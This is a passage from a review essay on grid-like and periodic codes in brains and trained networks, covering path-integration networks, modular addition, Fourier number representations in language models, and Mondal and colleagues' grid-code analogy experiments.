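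The strength of the sixfold signal had no clear relation to participants' judgements, but the judgements were more consistent with later ratings when the same brain region showed a stronger signal for the distance between two emotions. Ma and Kragel note that the strength of the sixfold signal did vary with behaviour in earlier studies where participants had to learn a space, including those with birds and smells. They suggest that their task may have hidden a link because participants judged only one dimension at a time and never had to combine the two.

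### A map that turns too slowly

If a grid-like code lets people transfer what they know, it should change before their behaviour does or at the same time. *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps* (Yu, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) tested this timing in 48 people. Participants moved coloured shields around a circular planet to block attacks, and each colour had its own target location. Occasionally, all the targets rotated together around the planet without warning. Someone who noticed the change for one colour could work out the new locations of the rest.

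In the scanner, the targets alternated between two arrangements 90° apart. A sixfold pattern repeats every 60°, so turning it by 90° is the same as turning it by 30°, which puts its peaks where its troughs were. The orientation estimated from one arrangement would therefore predict activity in the other if the code stayed fixed to the screen, but would predict peaks in place of troughs if the code turned with the targets.

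The right posterior parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain involved in planning movements, showed the second pattern. The lattice orientations in the two arrangements differed by more than 15° in 73% of participants. But a fourfold pattern also passed the test of whether the signal was stable within one arrangement. Yu and colleagues found no reliable grid-like code in the entorhinal cortex.

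Participants improved within a few trials of a rotation, before they had seen feedback for every colour. Evidence that the parietal code had turned appeared only in the third round of colours, 15 to 21 trials after the rotation, when performance had already levelled off. Participants with a stronger code were also no better at transfer.

This is the most direct evidence against the idea that a rotating grid-like code enables fast transfer, but the scanned task wasn't an ideal test. Participants had already practised both arrangements with the original colours, so they could have switched between two memorised layouts without rotating anything. Colours they had practised in only one arrangement did require inference, but only 10 of the 48 participants clearly did better than guessing on these. Every participant in a later session with new rotations showed transfer, but the researchers didn't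 scan them during that session.

Yu and colleagues give other reasons for caution. A single voxel may contain several grid modules with different orientations, which could hide a faster change, and the code may update more slowly when nothing on the screen signals a rotation. They also consider that the parietal code may contribute nothing to behaviour and be a by-product of how the brain handles two-dimensional tasks.

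Other brain signals were more closely related to success. With the original colours, people transferred better if their frontal and parietal regions distinguished more clearly between the shields. With the new colours, they did better if their orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, more strongly represented the targets' locations on the screen. Yu and colleagues had expected this region to represent the targets' positions relative to one another instead.

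## Grid-like and periodic codes that trained networks form on their own

Trained networks offer a fairly direct test of the acquisition claim, that a learner can develop a grid-like code and use it. Experimenters can easily switch off one type of unit in a network and see what the network can no longer do, which is rarely possible with cells in an animal's brain. They can also change the training and see whether a periodic code still appears. Researchers have learned the most from two tasks, path integration and arithmetic.

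### The first grid-like units in trained networks

Most of the navigation studies use a *recurrent network*, which feeds its activity at each step into the next, so it can keep track of position. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained one with 100 units. At each step it received the speed and direction of a simulated animal, and two output units were trained to give the animal's horizontal and vertical coordinates. Training also penalised strong activity and large input and output weights.

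Some units came to fire on a regular lattice, although nothing in the input was periodic. Others fired in stripes, along one wall, or in irregular patches. The units that responded to walls appeared first and those that fired on a lattice appeared later, roughly the order in which such cells mature in young rats.

Unlike the lattices of real grid cells, these had only a few repeats, and their shape depended on the arena. They tended to be rectangular in square arenas and were closer to triangular in hexagonal and triangular ones. Rats' grid cells form triangular lattices even in square boxes. Cueva and Wei pointed out that laboratory rats had presumably experienced spaces of several shapes, and suggested testing rats raised in a single square enclosure.

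In the same year, a team at DeepMind found hexagonal patterns in a larger network and used them for navigation. In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) trained their network to predict the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells instead of coordinates. At each training step they silenced a random half of the 512 units in the layer before the output, a technique called dropout. Of the 512 units, 129 (25%) had significantly hexagonal patterns. Their spacings clustered around 47, 70 and 106 cm, a ratio of about 1.5 between neighbouring clusters. Over 100 retrainings, grid-like units made up 23% of the layer on average, but none appeared without dropout or similar constraints.

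Banino and colleagues then built this network into an agent that learned by trial and error to find goals in virtual mazes. A second recurrent network chose the agent's moves. It received the current activity of the layer with the grid-like units and a copy of that layer's activity from the last time the agent reached the goal. When the researchers replaced the copy with activity from another location, the agent went straight to that location and circled there.

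The agent also coped with new situations. After training in mazes of 11 by 11 squares, it did well in mazes of 11 by 17 without further training, while the comparison agents did not. In one test maze, only one of five doors was open at first, and once all of them opened, the agent mostly took the most direct routes. In another maze, the shortest corridors had been closed at both ends throughout training, so the agent had never seen inside them, yet it used them as soon as they opened. An agent supplied with a place code did not take these shortcuts.

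These tests used an enlarged region and new routes, and the network learned its code rather than being given it. But three quarters of the units in that layer were not grid-like, so the comparison with a place code doesn't isolate the effect of periodicity. The most relevant evidence is that silencing the most grid-like units in the stored goal code hurt performance more than silencing other units. However, it is uncertain how grid-like those units were. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* reports a concern from Ben Sorscher and colleagues that smoothed random noise would score about as well for grid-likeness.

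### How far the training targets put the grids in

Sorscher and colleagues explained why some networks form clean hexagonal patterns, first in 2019 and more fully in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023). Their networks had to predict the activity of place cells. Each cell's activity was a bump around one position minus a wider, shallower bump, so the cell was excited near that position and suppressed in a ring around it.

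Any spatial pattern is a sum of waves of different lengths. In a plain bump the longest waves are the strongest, but subtracting a wider bump with the same total activity cancels them, so an intermediate length becomes the strongest. A network with limited resources then does best by representing waves of that length. If its activity can't be negative, the best arrangement is a triangular lattice.

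If the bumps have widths *s* and 2*s*, the strength of a wave with length 2π/*k* is proportional to

exp(−*s*²*k*²/2) − exp(−2*s*²*k*²),

which is greatest at a length of about 6.5*s*. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of leaky dynamics on predictive path integration accuracy*, still use targets of this type, with widths of 20 and 40 cm. In a large arena, the strongest waves would be about 1.3 metres long. The person who chooses the widths is therefore also choosing, to a large extent, the period of the grid.

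Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete argued in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022) against the idea that grid cells arise naturally from training on path integration. They reported that networks almost always learned to path-integrate but almost never formed grids unless researchers carefully tuned the training targets to produce them. They also reported that the resulting units lack key properties of real grid cells. In the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), Fiete says that relaxing any of the special requirements on the readout strongly weakens the grids, and that networks without grids still solve the task.

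Sorscher and colleagues replied later that year that their theory predicted this result, because grids appear reliably under the conditions it specifies and not otherwise. A survey that includes many other conditions will therefore find few grids. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) responded in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* by questioning those conditions, and concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

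Both sides accept that the choice of targets decides whether grids appear. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* treats the need for tuning as a minor objection, since the brain could have the right settings. It takes the objection about the targets' shape more seriously, because recorded place cells fit a plain bump better than a bump with a suppressed ring around it, and many of the more realistic targets produce no grids.

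Path integration alone doesn't require a grid, which matters more for the acquisition claim than whether the brain has such targets. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* describes a network that path-integrates without any grid cells. Small changes to the task also affect which codes form. When Redman, Acosta and colleagues trained networks to track several agents at once, the grid cells were weaker and the units responding to walls were stronger.

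### One module or several

The large capacity of a grid-like code depends on having several modules, but most training objectives yield only one. Some models have several, usually because their designers divided the units into modules before training. This fits the theory of optimal codes, in which several modules are better than one only under a nonlinear objective.

*Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells* (2023), which shares its lead researcher with the critique of Sorscher's theory, reports a network that forms several modules under an objective of this kind. The network has no place-cell targets and never learns the animal's true position. Instead, training imposes conditions on its activity:

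- Total activity stays at a fixed level, and no unit's activity is negative.
- Different positions get clearly different codes.
- Over short distances, the change in the code is proportional to the distance moved.
- The code as a whole takes up as little of the available range of activity as possible.

A network of 128 units trained in this way developed grids with several periods. Without further training, it also path-integrated accurately in larger environments and at different speeds. This is the clearest case of a trained network forming a multi-module code that carries over to a larger region, although the ability that carries over is tracking position, not answering new questions about it. The designers did not build the code into the network, but they based the training conditions on what theorists already knew about grid cells. The result therefore shows that training can produce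 the full code, but it doesn't show that training on an ordinary task will do so.

### Which units track the position

Even a clear grid pattern may be a by-product. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, tested this by removing units from a network of Sorscher's type. Its 4,096 recurrent units had learned to path-integrate in three environments, each with its own arrangement of place cells. The researchers found 604 units whose joint activity traced out a doughnut shape, as in real grid modules. Most of these units resembled band cells, and only 56 were also among the 604 most grid-like units, fewer than the roughly 89 expected by chance.

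Removing the most grid-like units did about as much harm as removing units at random, but removing the band-like units did far more. Once 200 of these were removed, the doughnut shape broke down and the network could hardly path-integrate.

*Self-Supervised Grid Cells Without Path Integration* (2024) reports a similar result for a network trained instead to preserve short distances. The researchers cut the movement signals to various groups of units and found that the more grid-like the units were, the less they contributed to path integration. A second network, which only had to encode fixed positions and never path-integrated, also formed grids.

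Grid cells may still contribute to the calculation. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, traced the flow of information by cutting connections between groups of units. In their network, the movement signal goes first to the band cells. Band and grid cells then update the position together, and the grid cells pass it to the output.

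A follow-up, *Neural strategy of cognitive map representation informs position encoding in visual transformer* (Chu, He and colleagues, 2026), suggests a reason for this division of labour. It compared hand-built band-cell and grid-cell circuits with equal numbers of neurons over paths of 1,200 steps. A band-cell circuit with 225 neurons tracked position about as precisely as a grid-cell circuit with 900. Grid cells need a two-dimensional sheet, so 225 neurons make a sheet of only 15 by 15. Band cells can handle each direction of movement on a separate ring, so the number of neurons grows in proportion to the resolution rather than to its square.

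Grid cells represented distance better. For a move of three steps east and four north, the straight-line distance is 5, but the total distance along the two axes is 7. Chu, He and colleagues found that networks trained to preserve straight-line distances developed grid-like units, while otherwise identical networks trained to preserve distances along the axes developed band-like ones.

These experiments undermine the inference from a hexagonal pattern to a function. A researcher who had found only the grid cells in one of these networks would probably have concluded that they perform path integration, and would have been largely wrong. A sixfold signal in a brain scan calls for the same caution. The experiments don't show that periodic codes are useless, because band cells are also periodic, and two sets of them with different directions still mark a position by its phases.

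The network of Schøyen and colleagues also shows that a periodic code doesn't guarantee transfer to new places. Its band-like units kept their doughnut shape in all three environments, which suggests a reusable structure. But when the researchers trained the model on 10 or 50 environments, it learned more slowly, its errors stayed higher and its spatial patterns became less distinct. When they trained it on one environment after another, it forgot the earlier ones. The network also failed in a fourth environment it had not trained on, but this result is less informative because the place cells there had a new random arrangement, and the network had no information from which to work out the correct outputs.

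### How small networks learn to add on a clock

Arithmetic is a cleaner case, because researchers can describe the trained network's calculation almost completely. In *modular addition*, the network receives two numbers and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by a fixed number, the modulus. Adding hours on a clock is modular addition with modulus 12. The task is closely related to path integration, since one number can be treated as a position on a ring and the other as a move around it.

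Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113. Each number from 0 to 112 was a separate symbol, so the inputs did not indicate which numbers were neighbours or even that they were numbers. The trained network still represented each number by sines and cosines, and combined these using the same rotation rule that moves a grid code.

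For example, in the sum 8 + 9 on a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 9 is at 270°. Their cosines are −0.5 and 0, and their sines are −0.87 and −1.

1. The cosine of the combined angle is the product of the cosines minus the product of the sines: (−0.5 × 0) − (−0.87 × −1) = −0.87.
2. The sine of the combined angle is (−0.87 × 0) + (−0.5 × −1) = 0.5.
3. These values belong to the angle 150°, which is the position of 5 on the clock.

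The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the result. The right answer gets 1, but its neighbours, 4 and 6, get 0.87, so a little noise could make a wrong answer score highest. With modulus 113, the neighbours would get 0.998. The network therefore uses several waves at once. On the clock, a second wave could go round five times in 12 hours, turning 150° each hour.

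| Possible answers | 5 | 4, 6 | 3, 7 | 2, 8 | 1, 9 | 0, 10 | 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score from 1 turn per 12 hours | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Score from 5 turns per 12 hours | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The gap between the right answer and the best wrong one grows from 0.13 to 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five waves, which completed 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles over the 113 numbers. Removing any of them from its output harmed performance, while removing waves of other frequencies did not.

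In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found other trained networks that add by averaging the two points instead of multiplying sines and cosines. For 8 and 9, the midpoint lies in the direction of 255°, and doubling this angle gives 150° again. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 0 and 6, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. Networks that use this method need other waves for such pairs.

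### The approximate Chinese remainder theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that these solutions to modular addition are versions of one method, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. They base this on analyses of single units, groups of units and whole networks in both transformers and multilayer perceptrons.

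The exact Chinese remainder theorem lets each of the 12 hours be identified by its remainders after division by 3 and 4. It can't split 113 numbers like this, because 113 is prime. But a wave that makes 14 turns over 113 numbers has a period of about 8.07, so 0, 8, 16 and 24 all have nearly the same phase, as do 105 and 97 on the other side of 0. A unit that fires at the peak of this wave therefore responds to numbers that nearly match those with the same remainder after division by 8. Waves with other periods pick out other such sets, and the right answer is the number that fits all of them.

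This is a grid-like code with periods that aren't whole numbers, and the network decodes it like a residue code. McCracken and colleagues show that, in networks that learn their own input codes or have more than one hidden layer, the number of waves needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus. Each extra wave rules out a roughly constant share of the remaining wrong answers.

There is little doubt that the network uses its periodic code here. The code emerged from training on ordinary inputs and outputs, without targets shaped like place cells. But the task favours a periodic code because it is itself periodic, and the network has to treat 113 as 0 to get the answers right.

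### Periods in language models

Language models trained on text also represent numbers partly by phases, even though ordinary addition doesn't wrap round. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) examined GPT-2-XL after extra training on addition problems and found strong waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, along with much slower ones. The slow waves gave the approximate size of the answer, while the fast ones determined details such as whether it was odd or even.

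Removing the slow waves tended to make the model's answers off by round amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, while removing the fast waves tended to make them off by only a few units.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models with six to eight billion parameters, including GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B, internally represent the numbers from 0 to 99. They could describe each number's representation well as a point on a kind of helix, made up of four circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 and one component that grows steadily with the number.

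Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use this helix by running a model on one sum and replacing its internal activity for one of the numbers with the values that the fitted helix gives for another number. This moved the model's answer towards the sum for the new number and worked nearly as well as copying all the activity for the new number. The periodic description therefore captures most of what the model uses, although the replacement also included the steady component.

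Levy and Geva (2024) reached a compatible conclusion in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. They could read each digit of a number from its own circle more reliably than the number's overall value. This fits the errors language models make, which often affect only one digit.

### Base-ten periods and coprime periods

The periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 repeat together after 100, so the four circles can label only 100 numbers, far fewer than if the periods shared no factor. The phase for period 100 already determines the other three phases.

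| Number | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 27 |
| 28 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 28 |
| 37 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 37 |
| 127 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 27 |

Only the steady component separates 127 from 27. Four circles with periods 7, 9, 10 and 11, which share no factors, would give 6,930 consecutive whole numbers a unique label each.

The extra circles help when the phases are imprecise. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle of period 100, so an error of up to 10° leaves about three candidates on either side. They are 36° apart on the circle of period 10, so the last digit is still clear despite the same error. Together the two circles identify the number, which is the nested reading of a grid code.

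Nested periods also make errors smaller. With periods 7, 9, 10 and 11, misreading the period-11 phase by one step shifts the estimate by 2,520. In the base-ten code, an error on the circle of period 100 typically shifts the estimate by a multiple of ten, because the circle of period 10 still gives the right last digit. For a model that also has to estimate, compare and round numbers, smaller errors may be more useful than a large range. The simplest explanation for the periods, though, is that people write numbers in base ten, so the last digit and the last two digits matter throughout the training text.

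Language models therefore provide evidence that networks can learn periodic codes for abstract quantities. They don't provide evidence that these codes form because they increase capacity, because the base-ten code makes almost no use of the combinations of its four modules.

### New pairs of numbers and larger numbers

The modular-addition network passes a test of compositional generalisation. Nanda and colleagues trained it on a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually answered almost all the others correctly. The held-out pairs were new combinations of numbers that had appeared in training. However, they were chosen at random, so this is an easier test than withholding a whole block of combinations, as on the lamp grid.

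The network fitted its training pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data but still did badly on new ones. Over the next 8,000 passes, the periodic circuit formed gradually, while performance on new pairs hardly improved. The network generalised only when training then removed the memorised answers. Both solutions fitted the training data, so the examples alone did not favour the periodic one. A penalty on large weights during training did, because the periodic solution needed smaller weights.

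It is hard to say which pairs of numbers are new to a language model, since its training text contains so many sums of small numbers. Zhou and colleagues offer indirect evidence that the code helps. Models that learned addition from scratch formed mainly low-frequency waves and were less accurate. When the researchers gave an untrained model the number representations of a pretrained one, it learned to add much better. Something in those representations, learned from general text, helped with arithmetic, but they contain more than phases, so the periodic code may not explain all of the improvement.

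A code for last digits can also serve several purposes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimates the size of the sum, while another combines the last digits, 6 and 9, to give a last digit of 5. The units in this second path were also active in different kinds of text, such as journal citations where the model had to work out a year from a volume number.

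These periodic codes don't by themselves extend to larger numbers. The modular network has no input symbol for 113 or any larger number. Language models split long numbers into pieces of a few digits, so a circle of period 100 for one piece can't give the whole sum. The model also needs ways to carry from one piece to the next and to track which pieces belong together, which the phases of the separate pieces don't provide.

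## Networks supplied with a grid code: analogy and arithmetic

A grid code computed from a formula can represent numbers that never occur in training, because the formula gives every position a code. Mondal and colleagues gave networks such a code, trained them on analogies and arithmetic in one corner of a large space, and tested them in the rest.

### The code and the tasks

The space consists of pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999. The formula for the grid units comes from a model of eye movements. Bicanski and Burgess (2019), in *A Computational Model of Visual Recognition Memory via Grid Cells*, used nine modules of 100 simulated grid cells to work out how the eyes should jump from one feature of a picture to the next. The activity of each unit is

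max(0, cos z₀ + cos z₁ + cos z₂),

where z₀, z₁ and z₂ are the phases of three waves that cross the space in directions 60° apart. The sum of the waves peaks on a triangular lattice, and taking the maximum with 0 removes negative activity. The shifts of the 100 units in a module are evenly spaced. Together, the 900 units cover a million positions.

The lowest frequency is 0.0028 cycles per step, and each module's frequency is √2 times the previous module's. The distance between neighbouring firing spots is 2/√3 times the wavelength, which gives the following spacings.

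| Module | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spacing in steps | 412 | 292 | 206 | 146 | 103 | 73 | 52 | 36 | 26 |

The analogies have the form "A is to B as C is to D", where each letter stands for a position. If A is (3, 5), B is (10, 9) and C is (20, 40), then B is 7 steps right of A and 4 steps up, so D is (27, 44). The network has to pick D from seven choices, so guessing is right about 14% of the time. Mondal and colleagues relate this to an old model of verbal analogies such as "king is to what as man is to woman", which also treats the answer as the fourth corner of a parallelogram.

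In training, both coordinates of every position lay between 0 and 99. The researchers then shifted each problem along the diagonal by adding a multiple of 100, up to 900, to every coordinate, or scaled it by multiplying every coordinate by a whole number up to 9.

The arithmetic problems add or multiply each coordinate separately. For example, (3, 5) + (10, 9) = (13, 14), and (3, 5) × (10, 9) = (30, 45). The network again has seven choices, and an extra input specifies the operation. In the tests, the correct answers lie in nine regions beyond the training range, and the last region runs from 900 to 999 on both coordinates.

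This test, one of the four kinds of generalisation test, uses a shifted or rescaled region. The problems never get longer, and the content doesn't change. The researchers held out a random 20% of the problems from the training region, so they didn't test a withheld block of combinations like the one on the lamp grid.

### Choosing one module by its determinant

Mondal and colleagues pass only some of the 900 units to the network that solves the problems. They first look for units whose activity varies a lot across the training region without duplicating that of other units. They measure this with the *determinant* of the covariance matrix, a table of how much each unit varies and how much each pair varies together. For two units with variances v₁ and v₂ and covariance c, the determinant is v₁v₂ − c².

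| Pair of units | v₁ | v₂ | c | Determinant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both vary, independently | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Both vary, almost in step | 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.76 |
| One hardly varies | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |

The determinant is largest for the first pair. With more units, it measures the volume over which their joint activity spreads.

A *determinantal point process* uses this quantity to choose varied sets of items. It assigns each set a probability proportional to the set's determinant, so similar items tend not to appear together. Physicists developed it to describe particles that repel one another, and engineers have since used it to make recommendations more diverse.

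Checking every possible set would take far too long, since even 100 units have about 10³⁰ subsets. Mondal and colleagues therefore give each unit a gate between 0 (closed) and 1 (open), and adjust the gates gradually to increase

log det(G(V − I) + I).

Here V is the covariance matrix of one module, G is a matrix with the gates on its diagonal, and I is the identity matrix. If all the gates are open, the formula gives the logarithm of the determinant of V. If they are all closed, it gives 0. In between, the determinant in the formula is an average of the determinants for all subsets of units, with each gate acting as the probability of keeping its unit.

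The whole procedure has four steps.

1. Measure how the units vary and covary over the training region.
2. Adjust the gates to get the highest score for each module.
3. Keep the module with the highest score and discard the other eight.
4. Train a network to solve the problems using the 100 units of that module.

Mondal and colleagues call this method DPP attention. Unlike attention in a transformer, it selects only once, before the network starts learning the task. The selection depends only on the training positions, not on correct answers or test positions.

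### Results with and without selection

The researchers tried two types of network in the last step. One was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it remembers. It had 512 hidden units, read A, B, C and one candidate answer in turn, and then scored that candidate. The other was a six-layer transformer, which received the same items together. They trained three networks for each condition on about 650,000 analogies or 80,000 arithmetic problems, and tested each on 20,000 problems per region.

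With the selected module, the LSTM and the transformer were both nearly perfect on analogies in every test region, whether shifted or rescaled, and on addition. The LSTM got 65% of the multiplication problems right, while every other method stayed below 20%. For the transformer, selection improved multiplication accuracy by about 40%, but, as with the LSTM, it remained well below accuracy on addition.

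Networks given the full grid code, without selection, generalised poorly. The LSTM that received all 900 units fitted its training analogies, but on analogies shifted to the test regions it did worse than any of the rival methods meant to prevent such overfitting. The transformer also did poorly on analogies, and got only about 20–30% of the arithmetic problems right. Although a transformer can learn to ignore parts of its input, training in one corner of the space evidently didn't teach this one which parts to ignore.

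Two gentler restrictions, switching off a random half of the units during training and penalising open gates, helped less than discarding eight modules. On shifted analogies, both generalised better than the unrestricted LSTM but much worse than the full method. Mondal and colleagues also let the determinant influence training continuously instead of using it to choose one module. Accuracy then fell to about 30–60% on shifted analogies and 20–40% on rescaled ones.

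They also replaced the grid code with a place code, and with a smoothed place code in which nearby units also respond. Smoothing helped, but both codes did much worse than the grid code, even with the determinant in the training objective. The place codes needed so much memory that the researchers could test them only in the nearest regions. When they removed the determinant from all the networks, the grid code still did better than the place codes, which were close to chance on shifted analogies.

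The failure of the unsmoothed place code was predictable, because the units for the test positions are inactive throughout training. The comparison with the full grid code is more informative, because networks given that code received everything the successful ones did, plus the units that uniquely identify each position, and the extra information made them generalise worse.

### How the selected module turns new regions into familiar ones

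Mondal and colleagues report that the selected module was always among the three with the highest frequencies, so its spacing was about 26, 36 or 52 steps, well below the training region's width of 100. A simplified example with one coordinate and a period of 26 shows why this matters.

| Problem | Numbers | Phases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3 : 10 :: 20 : 27 | 3, 10, 20, 1 |
| Shifted by 100 | 103 : 110 :: 120 : 127 | 25, 6, 16, 23 |
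| Training-region problem with the same phases | 25 : 32 :: 42 : 49 | 25, 6, 16, 23 |
| Original multiplied by 9 | 27 : 90 :: 180 : 243 | 1, 12, 24, 9 |
| Training-region problem with the same phases | 1 : 12 :: 24 : 35 | 1, 12, 24, 9 |

The network receives only the phases, so it can't distinguish 103 : 110 :: 120 : 127 from 25 : 32 :: 42 : 49. Problems at new positions therefore give it inputs of a familiar kind. The rule that solves the problem also holds in the new region. If B − A equals D − C, the two differences leave equal remainders when divided by the period, wherever the problem lies and however much the researchers stretch it.

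Addition generalises for the same reason, since the phases of A and B determine the phase of A + B. The network in effect learns to add phases, as the modular-addition networks did, but here the researchers supply the phases instead of leaving the network to learn them.

In the real code, the spacing isn't a whole number and the lattice has two dimensions, so a test problem usually has a close but not exact match in the training region. But the finest module's pattern repeats about 17 times within that region, so the training problems cover its phases densely.

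The five coarsest of the nine modules, however, have spacings greater than 100, so their patterns don't complete a full cycle in each direction during training. At a position such as (250, 250), some of their units are active in combinations that did not occur in training. A network trained on the full code can learn to rely on these modules and then fail when their phases are new.

This also explains why the determinant picks a suitable module. Over a training region 100 steps wide, a unit with a spacing of 412 goes through only part of its cycle, so its activity changes little and in much the same way as that of its neighbours. Units with a spacing of 26 go through several cycles and differ more from one another. The determinant therefore favours modules that cover their whole range of phases during training.

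If this account is right, the determinant isn't essential. A simpler rule, such as choosing a module whose pattern repeats several times within the training region, should also work on these tasks. Both rules should fail if the training region is too small for any module to complete a cycle. With a region 10 steps wide, for example, even the finest module would have phases in the tests that didn't occur in training.

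### What the network loses with the other modules

The large capacity of a grid code comes from combining modules, and the selection step removes that combination. The finest module repeats about 1,740 times across the space of a million positions, so roughly that many positions share each of its labels. The nearly perfect scores are therefore evidence that a periodic code is useful, but not that combining several periods is.

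The loss leaves the network unable to tell some answers apart. In the one-dimensional example, the correct answer to the shifted problem is 127, but the wrong choice 153 has the same phase because it is one period further on. Similarly, if a network had only this module, it could not tell 17 from 43 as the answer to 8 + 9.

In the two-dimensional code, if the finest module is selected, the most confusing wrong answers are near-copies of the correct position, about 26 steps above or below it, or about 22 steps to one side and 13 up or down. The test rarely offers these as choices, because each position has only about 16 near-copies among the other 9,999 positions in a 100 by 100 region. If the six wrong choices are spread evenly over the region, only about one problem in 100 contains a near-copy. Even if positions up to one step away from a near-copy were also confusing, only about 3% of problems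 would be affected. A network can therefore score nearly 100% without being able to identify the correct position.

A stricter test would place the wrong answers at the near-copies. A network that receives only the finest module should then have to guess among them and the correct answer, while one that combined several modules could still identify the correct answer.

Mondal and colleagues also ran a version without answer choices, in which the network had to produce a pattern of activity for the answer. The network's error was close to zero for analogies and addition in all the test regions. But the network had to produce only the 100 activities of the selected module, so this version didn't require it to identify a single position either.

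The discarded modules could in principle supply the missing information. The parallelogram rule holds in each module separately, and all the modules have the same structure. A network that learned the rule on a fine module could apply it to the coarse ones, work out D's phase in each, and combine the results into one position. This would use both the transfer and the capacity of the code, but the network would have to be designed to share one rule across modules, and neither the LSTM nor the transformer was.

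### Why multiplication is harder

Mondal and colleagues explain the lower score on multiplication by comparing the selected units' activity in the training and test regions. The average difference between regions was five times as large for multiplication as for addition, though small in both cases (0.001 against 0.0002, on a scale where 0 means the same pattern). They conclude that the code doesn't fully preserve the structure of multiplication problems.

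The formula for the code suggests a more specific reason. If the period were a whole number, the phases of two whole numbers would determine the phase of their product, just as they do for their sum. With period 26, for instance, 3 and 29 have the same phase, and so do 3 × 5 = 15 and 29 × 5 = 145. But the finest module repeats vertically every 25.77 steps, so the phases of 0 and 26 differ by 0.23 steps. Multiplying both numbers by 30 gives 0 and 780, whose phases differ by about a quarter of a period. The network can therefore receive almost identical inputs that require quite different answers.

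The triangular lattice adds another difficulty because its repeats link the two coordinates. The positions (0, 0) and (22.3, 12.9) have the same phase in the finest module, but multiplying both by (1, 2) gives (0, 0) and (22.3, 25.8), which have different phases. Separate modules for each coordinate, with whole-number periods, would avoid both problems, though the network would still have to learn a complicated table of products.

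Mondal and colleagues suggest that 65% might be enough for some purposes, such as the approximate multiplication that young children can do before they learn it at school. This comparison is doubtful because approximate multiplication means getting the size of the answer roughly right, and a single fine module gives no information about size. The network could confuse the correct product with an answer hundreds of steps away while rejecting one only a few steps off.

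### Temporal context normalisation

One of the rival methods achieves the same kind of invariance without a grid code. Webb, Dulberg and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation*, introduced *temporal context normalisation*, which rescales each unit's activity relative to the other items in the same problem. If z is a unit's activity for one item, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its activity across all the items, the method replaces z with

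γ(z − μ)/σ + β,

where γ and β are learned. For the numbers 3, 10, 20 and 27, the mean is 15 and the standard deviation is about 9.2, so before the learned adjustment the values become −1.31, −0.54, 0.54 and 1.31. Adding 100 to all four numbers, or multiplying them all by 9, gives exactly the same result. When the inputs are plain coordinates, every shifted or stretched problem is therefore identical to the original.

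Webb and colleagues tested the method on pictures of green squares that varied in brightness, size and two-dimensional position. Each property had 42 levels, and the networks trained on the lowest seven. Each analogy changed only one property, and the networks again chose from seven answers. Accuracy on the training region was about 99% with the method and 95% without any normalisation.

| Test region | With temporal context normalisation | Without normalisation |
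| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest shifted region | 77.0% | 23.9% |
| Farthest shifted region | 61.6% | 16.7% |
| Levels doubled | 77.8% | 20.9% |
| Levels multiplied by six | 48.7% | 16.7% |

These scores are lower than the nearly perfect ones Mondal and colleagues reported, but the task was harder because the networks had to extract brightness, size and position from pixels. Mondal and colleagues supplied the positions as whole numbers and computed the code directly from them.

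Mondal and colleagues also tested temporal context normalisation on their own task, applying it to the grid code after two learned layers and a learned output layer had transformed the 900 activities. It did far worse than their own method and, on rescaled analogies, slightly worse than the two gentler restrictions. But a grid code suits this normalisation less well than coordinates do, because moving a problem changes which units are active, and subtracting each unit's average can't undo that. The learned layers could have turned the phases back into coordinates, but they too had trained in only one corner. The comparison therefore shows that the method works poorly on this grid code, but not that a grid code is better than normalised coordinates.

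Both methods have drawbacks. Normalisation works well only if the items are grouped by problem. When Webb and colleagues normalised over groups of five items instead of four, mixing neighbouring problems, accuracy in the nearest shifted region fell to 41.5%. The selection method doesn't need this grouping when solving a new problem.

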